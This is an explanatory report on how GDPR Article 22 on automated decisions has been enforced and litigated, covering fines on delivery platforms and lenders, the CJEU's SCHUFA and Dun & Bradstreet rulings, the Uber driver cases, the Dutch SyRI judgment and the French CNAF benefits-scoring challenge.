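Fines are easier to count, though not by article. *ETid 2892*, an entry in the online database GDPR Enforcement Tracker, ranks a 2025 fine from Hamburg 253rd out of 3,059 GDPR fines. The Hamburg case was about automated refusals of credit cards, but the entry lists the articles breached as "Unknown", so a search for Article 22 would miss it. The six fines for automated decisions described below, from Italy, Germany and Sweden, equal about 0.2% of the number of fines in the database. There are surely others, but even sixty would be only 2%.

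### Complaints on all subjects

Complaints would be better evidence of what people do, but regulators' headline totals do not count those about automated decisions separately. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) reports 20,150 complaints for 2025, up from 17,772 the year before, and sorts them by sector. Work accounts for 23%, and banking, finance and credit for 5%, or about 1,000 complaints. That is roughly the most that could have been about an automated refusal of credit, unless the CNIL filed some of those complaints under another heading. The real number is probably much lower, since a complaint about a bank can also be about something else, such as a data leak.

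The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), received 42,881 data protection complaints in 2024/25, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Rising demand sees ICO consult on changes*. Replying to a freedom of information request, the ICO suggested it might be able to search complaints relating to Article 22, so it could be possible to count them.

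Regulators seldom issue sanctions, whatever the subject. The CNIL issued 83 in 2025, or one for every 243 complaints it received. *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026), by Good Law Project, a campaign group taking action against the ICO, counts two fines in a year with nearly 40,000 complaints. If a complaint about an automated decision were as likely to end in a sanction as the average French complaint, six fines would correspond to nearly 1,500 complaints. This estimate is crude, because the CNIL also sanctions organisations after inspections that no complaint prompted, and regulators in other countries work differently. Still, a handful of fines is compatible with quite a lot of complaints.

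Regulators also find more problems in the areas they choose to inspect. The CNIL's four priority themes for inspections in 2025 were mobile apps, the cybersecurity of local authorities, prison records and the right to erasure. Together they made up about 30% of its 323 inspections, and none of the themes was specifically about automated decisions.

Article 22 has therefore rarely been used in published decisions and fines. It is plausible that few complaints invoke it either, but the totals cannot confirm this, and they do not measure requests that people make directly to companies.

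### Delivery riders in Italy

Among these cases, food delivery companies received the largest fines for automated decisions. *Abstract of Italian SA's order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, describes the first. Foodinho is an Italian company partly owned by the Spanish delivery group Glovo. Its "excellence system" scored riders, and the score determined who had priority in booking work slots. Another system, Jarvis, allocated orders. The Garante opened the case as part of its own supervision work and issued its order on 10 June 2021.

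The Garante accepted that Foodinho needed the automated processing to perform its contracts with the riders, so one of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. But it found no sign that Foodinho had put in place the safeguards this exception requires, such as human review. Foodinho also broke Article 13, because its privacy notice did not mention that it profiled riders.

A Foodinho rider who kept getting poor slots was not told that a score existed and had no procedure for challenging it. Foodinho's riders probably made no requests for human review, but that would not mean they were content.

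The Garante fined Foodinho €2.6 million. It had also found other breaches, including ones concerning storage periods, security, risk assessment and labour law, so we cannot tell how much of the fine was for Article 22. It ordered the company to provide human review, check regularly that its algorithms produced fair and accurate results, and prevent discriminatory use of customers' ratings. The company had 60 days to start the changes and another 90 to finish reworking the algorithms. According to a Garante press release (2021), about 19,000 riders worked for the company at the time of the inspection.

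The Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million the same year and again imposed corrective measures. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that Deliveroo collected too much data about its riders, used it to rate them and assign work automatically, and was not open enough about how the algorithms worked. Much of the regulator's decision rested on Italian labour law, which forbids platforms from cutting workers' opportunities because they refused a job. A court in Bologna had already found Deliveroo's ranking of riders discriminatory in December 2020, without deciding whether Article 22 applied.

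In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho again, for €5 million. The case affected about 35,000 riders, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker. The company was still rating riders and allocating tasks automatically, and it still gave them no way to obtain human intervention or contest the results. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* lists the "gamification" of shifts and dismissals without a way to appeal among the violations of Article 22. The Garante also found that Foodinho had tracked riders' locations outside working hours.

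The second order repeated some of the first order's requirements. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that Foodinho again had to prevent discriminatory uses of customer feedback. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the company said this time that it would not contest the measures and would pay a reduced fine. The Garante gave it an extra 90 days because the changes were technically complex.

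Because a regulator enforced the rules, the riders did not have to act themselves, and one order covered all of them. But three years after the first order, the safeguard the Garante had demanded was missing. Either Foodinho had never properly introduced it or the changes had not lasted. By then, the number of riders affected had almost doubled.

### Refused credit cards in Germany

The German cases began with a refusal that the customer could see. According to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, a customer with a good credit history and a high income applied to the bank for a credit card, and software rejected the application. The customer asked for the reasons and the basis of the decision. The bank refused to give them, which made the decision hard to contest, and the customer complained to Berlin's data protection authority.

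On 31 May 2023 the Berlin authority fined the bank €300,000. It applied the general duty of transparency in Article 5, the right in Article 15 to meaningful information about the logic involved, and the safeguards in Article 22(3). These provisions were connected because the customer needed the information to challenge the refusal. BlnBDI (2024), the authority's press release on its annual report for 2023, gives a total of €549,410 in fines on private organisations that year, so this fine made up more than half.

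The Hamburg case was similar but involved several customers. HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim review by the city's data protection authority, says that a financial company used algorithms to reject their credit card applications although they had good credit. When they asked why, the company did not give them enough information. According to the blog datenschutz notizen, it sent boilerplate. The authority fined the company €492,000 after considerably reducing the amount because the company had cooperated and worked hard to improve how it handles such requests. The company accepted the fine.

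Hamburg's announcement does not say who started the case. A complaint seems likely because the refused customers had already asked the company for reasons, but the authority could also have found their letters during an inspection.

In both cities, the regulator imposed a fine for failing to explain why applicants were refused a card. Neither fine depended on whether the applicants should have received their cards. The improvement reported in Hamburg was in the handling of customers' rights, and the scoring may not have changed. This is a fairly modest result for a person who wanted the card, although the next customer who asks for reasons should get a better answer.

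A complaint in Austria led to a stronger remedy. The energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft had turned away a customer based on an automated credit assessment by the credit agency KSV1870. The privacy organisation noyb complained on the customer's behalf on 29 August 2024. On 25 September 2025, PPC Land reports, the Austrian authority ruled that KSV1870's calculation and transmission of risk indicators was an automated decision that Article 22 prohibited. The authority immediately restricted the processing and ordered both companies to disclose more. The ruling applies to the scoring itself, following the CJEU's approach in OQ's case.

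The customer in Austria, however, had help from noyb, which specialises in such complaints, and a decision about an energy contract still took almost 13 months. Most people would have found another supplier long before then.

### Cases decided under other rules

A count limited to Article 22 leaves out some systems that ranked or assessed people. In February 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank more than €650,000 for using AI to detect emotions in recorded customer calls. The software rated how upset or impatient callers were, and the bank prioritized calling back those with the highest ratings.

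The Hungarian authority did not assess the system under Article 22. It concluded early on that the AI made no direct decisions and only provided a basis for what the bank or its employees did next. It found instead that the bank had breached rules on lawfulness, transparency, purpose limitation and the right to object, among others, and gave it 60 days to comply. After the CJEU's 2023 ruling, an authority would have to examine more carefully how closely employees followed such a ranking. But Article 22 might still not have applied, because waiting longer for a call from the bank is usually a minor inconvenience. The customers were still protected, probably sooner than if the authority had first had to settle what counts as a decision.

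Poland's authority took a similar approach to Toyota Bank Polska, which profiled people in connection with credit. The EDPB reports that the authority fined the bank a total of €132,000 for shortcomings in its records, its risk assessment and the position of its data protection officer, the employee who monitors compliance. The bank had to meet its duties in these areas whether or not a customer objected.

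*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) discusses a Swedish case about the duty to inform people in advance. In March 2022 the Swedish authority fined Klarna, a bank known for letting online shoppers pay later. Klarna's privacy notice listed the types of data it used for automated credit decisions, such as contact and financial information, but the authority also wanted it to state which circumstances always lead to a refusal. Applicants could use that information before being refused, and they would not have to write to the bank to get it.

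Regulators sometimes intervened before a system had affected anyone. The government office of Saxony wanted software to rank job applicants by fixed criteria and decide on that basis alone whom to invite to interviews. The state's data protection authority concluded in its 2019 annual report that this would be a solely automated decision with significant effects and that none of the exceptions seemed to fit. In 2020 a Bulgarian school asked its national authority whether it could install facial recognition and temperature checks at the entrance and turn away students and teachers who refused the monitoring. The authority replied that turning them away would violate Article 22. As with GAMIN, neither intervention required a complaint from an affected person.

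In April 2019, the Finnish authority ordered the credit company Svea Ekonomi to stop automatically rejecting applicants above an age limit. It reasoned that age alone does not show whether someone can or will repay a loan. To rely on the exception for contracts, the company would also have to consider the applicant's finances. The authority imposed no fine, but its order, unlike the German fines, changed one of the criteria for getting credit.

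### The CNIL's advice to lenders

The CNIL returned to credit in May 2026 with guidance for companies that lend to consumers, including for home purchases. Its *Recommandation concernant l’évaluation de la solvabilité* (2026) is not binding, but a lender that departs from it must justify and document its alternative. The guidance applies Article 22 to any assessment in which an automated tool leads to an application being accepted or refused without significant human intervention.

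Lenders can still automate these decisions where legislation authorises it and provides safeguards. The CNIL's example is a French provision on consumer credit, which it says enters into force on 20 November 2026. Before that date, and wherever no such law applies, lenders must show that automation is necessary to conclude the contract. The CNIL also accepts that lenders may use nationality in three broad categories (French, other EU and other), so it has not reopened the dispute it lost to them in 2001.

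Applicants should learn, as soon as the lender receives their application, that they can ask for a re-examination if the application fails. They must then be able to explain their financial situation, possibly in an interview, which can be remote. This is weaker than the European Commission's 1992 suggestion that a human study negative scores, because the applicant still has to ask. But many people who would not otherwise have known about the review will hear of it when it matters to them.

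The CNIL also says that someone who uses the right of access must receive their score and whatever they need to understand it, such as the minimum score for getting the loan. The lender can explain the outcome by showing how different data would have changed it, for example with a calculator that lets applicants alter their income or expenses, but it cannot just hand over a complex formula.

The advice could matter most where a lender says that Article 22 does not apply because its employees make the decisions. The CNIL recommends that such lenders document, in their mandatory impact assessment, that human involvement is significant in granting or refusing each application. They can consider, for example, whether the tool's output is understandable and how the decision procedure works. An inspector could then compare this account with how often employees depart from the score. The accompanying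 checklist, the CNIL's *Évaluation de la solvabilité dans le cadre de l’octroi de crédit* (2026), includes the same recommendation. Under it, lenders that rely on the contract exception to automate decisions should also document why automation is objectively necessary.

It is too early to know whether lenders will follow any of this. If they do, published complaints could rise because more refused applicants know their rights, or fall because applicants resolve their disputes by talking to the bank.

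### Who started the cases

The two best-known CJEU cases on Article 22 began with people who had been refused something. One is OQ's case about SCHUFA. In the other, a mobile phone operator refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK, who had a good credit score, took the matter to the Austrian authority.

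The table adds these two to the regulators' cases above that involved Article 22 or the duty to explain automated decisions. It also includes Deliveroo, which Mike discusses together with Foodinho. It omits the Hungarian and Polish banks because their regulators relied on other rules.

| Who started it | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | SCHUFA, Germany (CJEU, 2023) | A score can itself be an automated decision |
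| Affected person | Deutsche Kreditbank, Berlin (2023) | €300,000 fine for not explaining a refusal |
| Affected person | Dun & Bradstreet, Austria (CJEU, 2025) | Right to an intelligible explanation |
| noyb, for an affected person | KSV1870, Austria (2025) | Limits on scoring, disclosure ordered |
| Regulator | Foodinho, Italy (2021) | €2.6 million fine, human review ordered |
| Nobody affected yet | State government office, Saxony (2019) | Planned ranking of applicants found non-compliant |
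| Nobody affected yet, school asked | School entrance checks, Bulgaria (2020) | Planned refusals of entry found unlawful |
| Unclear | Svea Ekonomi, Finland (2019) | Age limit to be corrected |
| Unclear | Deliveroo, Italy (2021) | €2.5 million fine, corrective measures |
| Unclear | Klarna, Sweden (2022) | Fine for an inadequate privacy notice |
| Unclear | Foodinho, Italy (2024) | €5 million fine, further measures |
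| Unclear | Financial company, Hamburg (2025) | €492,000 fine, better handling of requests |

At least four of the twelve cases began with an affected person, and as many as nine did if all the unclear ones are included. So individuals have done much to get Article 22 applied, even if few have tried to use it. All four confirmed cases involve creditworthiness, where people receive a definite refusal and have a company to ask about it. The one case that a regulator is known to have started involves riders, who would have found it much harder to learn why they were getting less work.

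These patterns could easily change with more cases. The twelve are not a random sample, because regulators choose which decisions to publicise, and fines attract far more attention than complaints that end with a letter. The labels are also uncertain, because a regulator may open an investigation on its own initiative after a tip from a worker. Each case counts once, however many people it affected, so the case about the Berlin customer's credit card has the same weight as one about the working conditions of 35,000 riders.

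## What have claimants won in court?

OQ and CK, the two people whose refusals reached the CJEU, obtained rulings that courts across the EU must follow, but it is much less clear what they gained for themselves. Other claimants had more help. A union backed Uber and Ola drivers, and coalitions of organisations challenged welfare algorithms in the Netherlands and France.

### OQ and the credit score

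OQ's case was about SCHUFA's handling of her data, not the lender's refusal. The authority in Hesse had rejected her complaint because it saw no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring.

SCHUFA argued that judges could check whether the authority had dealt with the complaint but could not review the content of its decision. The CJEU disagreed and held that such decisions are subject to full judicial review. This may matter as much to complainants as the ruling on scoring, because a regulator that dismisses a complaint after a brief look must now expect a judge to review the merits. SCHUFA also argued that there was nothing left to decide because it had erased the score. The CJEU answered the questions anyway, because it presumes that a national court needs the answers it asks for.

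On the main question, the CJEU treated the score itself as the decision because lenders drew strongly on it. SCHUFA had calculated the score by computer with no person involved, so the "solely" condition was met. The lenders' behaviour mattered only for the last condition, the seriousness of the effects. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had instead looked for a person between the score and the loan, and found one at the bank.

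The weakness of this approach is that SCHUFA's legal position now depends on what its clients do. The same score could count as a decision when one bank uses it but not when another does, and SCHUFA may not know which applies. The CJEU accepted this because applicants would be worse off if only the bank's refusal counted, since a company could then avoid Article 22 by splitting the scoring and the refusal between two firms.

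The CJEU also held that Article 22 is "a prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if nobody invokes it individually. Under the ruling, if lenders draw strongly on a score, producing that score is illegal unless one of the three exceptions applies.

SCHUFA's best candidate for a law that authorised its automated decisions was a German statute on scoring. The Wiesbaden judges seriously doubted that it did, because it regulates how companies use scores but not how they produce them. The CJEU left them to decide this, but added that a national law cannot authorise profiling that breaks the GDPR's general rules.

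After more than five years, OQ had a favourable answer to a legal question, and her case went back to Wiesbaden. The CJEU had no power in a case of this kind to order anyone to give her a loan or compensation. She had one lawyer, while SCHUFA and the state of Hesse had two each. Four governments and the European Commission also submitted observations. It is not known who paid OQ's lawyer. The CJEU leaves the national court to decide on the parties' costs.

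Other people gained more. The Austrian authority relied on the same approach in 2025 when it restricted KSV1870's scoring. The German government proposed new rules on scoring in 2024, but parliament did not pass them before the 2025 election. SCHUFA has since developed a simpler score with twelve criteria that consumers can look up. The judgment was probably one reason, though the company also faced public pressure to be more open.

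Mondaq's *Revisiting the CJEU's ruling on CRA scoring and data retention* also describes a second judgment from the same day, on how long credit agencies may keep data. After six months, Germany's public insolvency register deleted the record that a court had released someone from their remaining debts, but SCHUFA kept its copy for three years. The CJEU held that SCHUFA could not keep it longer than the register did. SCHUFA had already cut the period to six months in the spring of 2023, which it said would benefit about 250,000 people. The claimants in this case relied on ordinary rules about lawful processing and erasure. A six-month limit is easy to apply to everyone, whereas finding out how strongly a bank draws on a score takes an investigation.

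### CK and the phone contract

CK's dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract led to two sets of Austrian proceedings. The data protection authority first ordered Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the credit agency that had assessed her, to tell her about the logic involved. The agency appealed. In 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had neither given CK meaningful information nor properly justified withholding it, according to heise online's news report *ECJ*.

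CK had won a final ruling, but she still did not get her explanation. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused because it thought the agency had already disclosed enough. CK then had to sue the city. The second court was unsure how much an explanation must contain and asked the CJEU in 2022.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable a person to "understand and challenge the automated decision", as its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), puts it. The company must describe, concisely and in plain terms, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach their result. Neither a mathematical formula nor a complete description of every step is sufficient, because most people could not use either.

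The CJEU suggested that it may be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose CK had failed the check because she had moved house three times in two years. Learning that she would have passed with one move would be more useful to her than the formula, and she could correct the agency if she had moved only once. But to check whether frequent movers pay their phone bills less reliably, she would need data about other people, which an individual explanation does not normally include.

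CK had a particular reason to want an answer, because she had been refused for poor credit despite her good score. Either the agency had used information it had not disclosed to her, or the phone company had misread the result. She could not find out which without seeing how the agency had processed her data.

### Trade secrets

Like SCHUFA, Dun & Bradstreet Austria relied on trade secrecy. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, from datenschutz notizen, explains that the CJEU also had to consider section 4(6) of the Austrian Data Protection Act, which generally excluded access that would endanger a business secret.

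The CJEU held that this provision violated EU law, because a country cannot decide in advance that a company's interest in secrecy generally outweighs a person's interest in disclosure. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two interests and decides how much to disclose.

This improves claimants' position, since a company can no longer settle the question by writing "trade secret" in a letter. But claimants may never see the disputed material themselves. The authority or court will normally receive it only after a claimant has complained or sued, so a customer who accepts the company's first letter is no better off than before.

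### The dispute over a right to explanation

CK's case also largely resolved an academic argument that began before the GDPR applied. In 2016 the computer scientist Bryce Goodman and the statistician Seth Flaxman wrote that the regulation would create a "right to explanation". The following year three Oxford researchers, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, argued that no such right existed.

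The Oxford researchers distinguished between explaining how a system works in general and explaining why it made a particular decision. In their view, the GDPR guaranteed only the first. The preamble mentions an explanation of a specific decision, but it is not binding. Articles 13 to 15 use the same words to describe the information a company must provide about a system's logic, and Article 13 requires the company to provide it before it makes a decision. The researchers concluded that the words must have the same limited meaning in Article 15.

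The legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. A person can make an access request after a refusal, so there is no reason to limit the answer to what the company could have said before the decision.

The CJEU took a position close to that of Selbst and Powles. It found a right to an explanation in Article 15, reasoning that people need to understand a decision to exercise their rights under Article 22. Bygrave had already reached much the same result from the right to contest a decision.

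Wachter and her colleagues were right that Article 22 itself does not mention explanations. The right to an explanation comes from Article 15, so a company has to explain an individual result only when someone asks. The specific duty to describe the logic applies to decisions that meet the conditions of Article 22. If a loan officer really did assess the application, the applicant can still ask for her data, but this judgment does not clearly entitle her to an account of how the software evaluated her application.

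### Suing on other people's behalf

OQ and CK each had to pursue their cases for years. Article 80 of the GDPR is supposed to reduce that burden by letting non-profit bodies act for people if they work in the public interest and are active in data protection. Under its first paragraph, a person can authorise such a body to complain to a regulator or sue for them, and also to claim compensation if national law permits. noyb gave this kind of help to the Austrian customer whom the energy supplier had turned away.

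Under the second paragraph, a country may also allow organisations to act without authorisation from anyone, although not to claim compensation. In 2022 the CJEU ruled in favour of a German consumer federation that had sued Meta on this basis. It was enough that the processing could affect identifiable people, so the federation did not have to name an affected user or show that a specific person's rights had been breached.

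Letting organisations sue on their own initiative under Article 80 of the GDPR could help people who do not know that software has made a decision about them. But each country chooses whether to allow this, and an organisation still has to discover the system, understand it and find the money to sue. The main court challenges to automated decisions that organisations have supported did not depend on Article 80. The drivers sued in their own names, while the Dutch and French coalitions used national procedures that already let associations challenge the state.

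### Uber and Ola drivers

In 2020 drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam, where both had their European offices. Most of the drivers worked in the United Kingdom, where Ola, an Indian company, then operated. They had support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union, a British union, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data. Crowdfunding covered part of the cost.

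Some drivers wanted to know how the apps allocated journeys, set pay and rated them. Others had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud, and said that software had dismissed them. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court rejected Uber's argument that the drivers were misusing the right of access because the union wanted the data for its own purposes. People do not have to explain why they want their data, and helping their union to negotiate does not seem a good reason to refuse them.

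The drivers mostly lost their claims about automated decisions at first. The District Court accepted that Uber employees had investigated the suspected fraud before closing the accounts. The drivers won on one point against Ola, whose software deducted money from their earnings for journeys it classified as invalid, without human involvement. The court held that this was an automated decision with significant effects and ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria.

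The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed the result on 4 April 2023, less than three years after the first claim. It looked more closely at what Uber's employees had done and concluded that human involvement in some of the drivers' dismissals had been little more than symbolic. It also found automated decisions in matters such as allocating journeys and calculating fares. The court ordered both companies to give the drivers more information and did not accept trade secrecy as a general reason to refuse.

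The drivers therefore won explanations, which could help someone contest a dismissal but did not restore anyone's account or income. In February 2021, another Amsterdam judgment had ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers. Uber had not taken part in that case and said it had not known about it, so the judgment is weak evidence of what claimants can win when a company defends itself.

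Even the explanations were slow to arrive. In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not told two drivers enough about their dismissals and owed €584,000 in penalties, which had built up at €4,000 a day. Under Dutch law the penalties go to the claimants, so this was a large sum for two people. It was also close to the fines that German regulators imposed for refusing credit cards without explanation. Daily penalties make a company take an order in an individual case more seriously.

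The orders covered only the drivers who had sued. Other drivers could cite the judgments, but Uber did not have to send explanations to everyone it had dismissed. The union probably gained more than any one driver, because it learned how the systems worked and had a precedent for the next dispute.

### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It linked records from different public bodies, including records of people's work, debts, housing and benefits, and used a risk model to select some people for investigation. The authorities did not tell people individually that the system had flagged them. A person could ask whether they were in the register of risk reports, but first had to suspect it.

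A group of civil society organisations sued the Dutch state in 2018 over the legislation behind SyRI. Two well-known writers and the trade union federation FNV joined them as claimants. Because they were challenging the legislation, they did not need to find a benefit claimant whom SyRI had wrongly accused.

On 5 February 2020, about two years after the case began, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court agreed that the state may use new technology against fraud. But the government had not disclosed SyRI's risk model or indicators, so neither the people affected nor the judges could check how the system selected people or rule out that it discriminated. Discrimination was a particular concern because the authorities had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods.

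The court discussed Article 22 but left open whether SyRI's reports were automated decisions as the GDPR defines them. It thought that a report significantly affected a person's private life, even though the report had no legal consequences by itself. By relying on the Convention, the judges avoided deciding how much an investigator had to do before a decision stopped being automated.

The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI. The claimants neither sought nor received any personal benefit, but the ruling protected everyone whose data the system could have used. The ruling did not end the linking of government records. It rejected one set of rules for lack of safeguards, which left the government free to try different ones. In 2024 the Dutch parliament approved a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by critics, on data sharing between public bodies and private partners.

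### The French family benefits algorithm

The French case is about a much larger system, an algorithm that the national family benefits fund, CNAF, uses to estimate how likely each household is to have been overpaid. Local offices use the scores to choose whom to check. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), an announcement by La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group and one of the claimants, says the algorithm analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores a month. Being unemployed, having a low income or receiving disability benefits can all raise a score.

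The claimants first asked CNAF to abandon the system. According to Amnesty International's (2024) translation of the court application, they treated the fund's silence as a refusal, dated 16 September 2024. A month later, they challenged the refusal before the Conseil d'État. *15 organisations de la société civile attaquent l'algorithme de notation* (2024), a press release by the social workers' association ANAS, describes the case as the first of its kind against a public-service body's targeting algorithm. Fifteen organisations brought the case, and by January 2026 there were 25, including trade unions, anti-poverty groups and associations of disabled people. They want the algorithm banned and have also asked for their legal costs.

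The claimants rely on data protection law, including Article 22, and on the ban on discrimination. For Article 22 to apply, they have to show that the score largely determines who is checked, and that a check affects people seriously enough. CNAF says the algorithm only helps its staff target checks.

The fund's advisers were not sure that this would be enough. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of an ethics committee working group, records a "real risk" that courts would regard the system as making automated decisions, even with a person involved. The group based this view on OQ's case. In the fund's favour, it noted that under the old model 37% of the files with the highest scores (0.9 or above) were not checked in the following twelve months.

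That figure is weak evidence that staff disagree with the computer. They see the files in order of score, and the same minutes state that almost all of those in the top 1% are checked. If an office works down the list until it runs out of time, many high-scoring files will remain unchecked without anyone having disagreed with the computer. A better test would be how often an employee looked at a high-scoring file and decided against a check, but the minutes do not include that number.

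The discrimination argument depends on statistics that no single claimant would have. Single-parent families made up 49% of the top 1% of scores under the old model, but only 27% of the large, long-running overpayments that the algorithm is meant to find. CNAF can answer that single parents are more likely to have been overpaid, since 31% had a long-running overpayment, compared with 18% of all households. A model that concentrates on the highest risks will exaggerate such a difference. The legal question is whether finding more overpayments justifies checking single parents so much more often, and the working group accepted that CNAF has the burden of proof.

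A mother who receives a letter about a check could not make this argument alone, because she would not know her score and the check might be reasonable given her file. The coalition obtained an internal study from 2025, which it says acknowledges discriminatory effects, and submitted it in December. The Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, also supported the coalition and had confirmed the discrimination in an opinion to the Conseil d'État in October.

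CNAF had refused to release the code of the algorithm it was then using. On 15 January 2026 it published the code of its current model. CNAF (2026) says it introduced that model the same month, so it was not the system the claimants had originally challenged. On 28 January La Quadrature du Net formally requested the old version's code. In a brief to the Conseil d'État the following month, it said it had received no reply (La Quadrature du Net, 2026).

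The written phase was due to close at the end of January, and the claimants expected a hearing in the spring of 2026. They also want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the CJEU, which could produce a ruling for the whole EU on algorithms that select people for investigation. But the CJEU took a little over two years to answer the questions in OQ's case and about three in CK's. At that speed, an answer to a reference made in 2026 would come in 2028 or 2029. CNAF might have replaced its model again by then, since its advisers already describe the current one as transitional.

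### Did organisations do better than individuals?

| Case | Time taken | Who carried the case | Effect on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OQ (SCHUFA) | 5 years 2 months, complaint to CJEU | OQ, funding unknown | Scores can count as decisions across the EU |
| CK (Dun & Bradstreet Austria) | Over 5 years, first court win to CJEU | CK, funding unknown | Explanations owed on request across the EU |
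| Uber and Ola drivers | Under 3 years, first claim to appeal ruling | Drivers, with a union, a non-profit and crowdfunding | A precedent, but no order for other drivers |
| SyRI | About 2 years, claim to ruling | Civil society groups and a trade union federation | System ended |
| CNAF | 16 months by February 2026, then still pending | 25 organisations | Code of the new model published |

The cases backed by organisations appear faster mostly for reasons other than that backing. OQ and CK had to wait for the CJEU, unlike the drivers and the SyRI claimants. OQ also waited almost 20 months for the Hesse authority to decide on her complaint, a step the organisations skipped by going straight to court. The times are also measured from different starting points, because the dates of the original refusals are not known for OQ and CK.

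The difference in results is more convincing. The individuals and the drivers asked for information about themselves, and the courts gave it to them. The Dutch and French coalitions each asked a court to stop an entire system, and the Dutch coalition succeeded. An organisation can make such a demand more easily because it does not need a loan or a job at the end of the case. It can also pay for statistics and expert advice that would not be worth the expense for someone disputing a €10 phone contract.

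However, SyRI was a government programme based on a specific law, which the judges could measure against a human rights treaty. Uber's app had no equivalent law for them to strike down. A single benefit recipient with a good lawyer might have won against SyRI on the same grounds. The organisations may have succeeded because of the kind of system they chose to challenge, and five disputes are too few to separate this from the effect of their money and expertise.

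The selection is also skewed towards success. Organisations can choose a strong case and prepare it for years, whereas people like OQ have to argue about whatever happened to them. Claims that failed early or were settled rarely become well known, so we cannot tell from these cases how often either group wins. No court in these cases has yet used Article 22 to shut down a system. The French claimants could be the first to get that result, if the Conseil d'État accepts that a score placing a family at the top of a list already determines whether someone will check that family.

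## Did organisations design their systems around the definition?

The French family benefits fund says that its algorithm only helps staff decide whom to check. This is a common defence, because an organisation can avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision. *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR* (Davis and Schwemer, 2023) reports that some commentators call this a legal loophole. One reason people rarely invoked the right may be that organisations arranged their decisions to fall outside it. Another may be that organisations obeyed the rule, which left people little to object to.

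### Where claims fail

In January 2021 Spain's data protection authority ruled that Article 22 did not apply to CaixaBank's profiling of its customers, because the bank's employees used their own judgement when they decided on credit and prices. The authority reached the same conclusion about the dating app Grindr in 2022. Mike reports that Grindr's employees examined automated warnings before they removed content or blocked accounts.

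A similar argument succeeded in Austria, where the public employment service had software that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their predicted chances of finding work. Counsellors gave the most intensive help to the middle group. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court treated the software as decision support, which Article 22 does not cover (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022, *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*). The judgment is a weak guide to the law today because it came before the CJEU ruled in OQ's case that a score can itself be the decision.

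Claimants find it hard to dispute that a human was involved in a decision. A refused applicant can describe how the refusal affected them, but only the organisation knows how long its employee spent on the file and how often that employee disagrees with the computer's result. A claimant who loses on this point may also be denied an explanation. When the Amsterdam District Court ruled that humans had been involved in Uber's decisions, it also refused the drivers information about the algorithm's logic (EU Law Analysis, 2021). Four dismissed drivers won on appeal, where Uber could not substantiate what its reviewers in Kraków had done. The outcome can therefore depend on who has to prove that a person was really involved.

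Other claims have failed because the effects seemed too small. The District Court thought temporary suspensions for suspected fraud were reversible and the allocation of journeys had only short-term effects, though the appeal judges were stricter about allocation. Mike suggests asking whether the software has changed a person's standing. A driver can miss one journey and get the next, but may do worse on every later journey if the software has marked them down.

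In *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) also limits the scope of Article 22 mainly by looking at a decision's effects. It counts as a decision any choice by a system that has consequences for an individual. But in its view, a light, routine check of a tax return does not normally affect someone significantly, even if it takes up their time and makes errors more likely to be found. Consequences that last or recur can be significant, as can automatically storing a risk result or sharing it for other purposes.

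Regulators do not fully agree on what a decision is. Some British employers use online forms that automatically reject applicants without the legal right to work. The ICO's *Key findings* do not count these rejections as decisions, because the software applies a fixed rule and does not evaluate the person. But the Finnish authority applied Article 22 to Svea Ekonomi's age limit for borrowers, which was also a fixed rule.

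These conditions exclude many people, but they cannot fully explain why the right is rarely used. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *ADM Case Law under the GDPR*, call the threshold high but note that courts and regulators have often found it met. Organisations that avoid Article 22 also still have other obligations. In the same case, the Spanish authority fined CaixaBank €6 million for not properly telling customers about the profiles and for obtaining their consent invalidly.

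### How regulators judge a reviewer

Courts and regulators examine the organisation around the reviewer as well as the reviewer. According to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, the factors they consider include reporting lines, internal policies, staff training, and whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result.

A Portuguese case from May 2021 shows why formal authority to make the final decision is not enough. A university wanted to use software that watched students through their webcams during exams and scored how likely they were to be cheating. The university argued that professors would make the final decisions. The Portuguese authority rejected this argument because the university had given professors no guidance on interpreting the scores. Without criteria of their own, professors might routinely approve the software's results.

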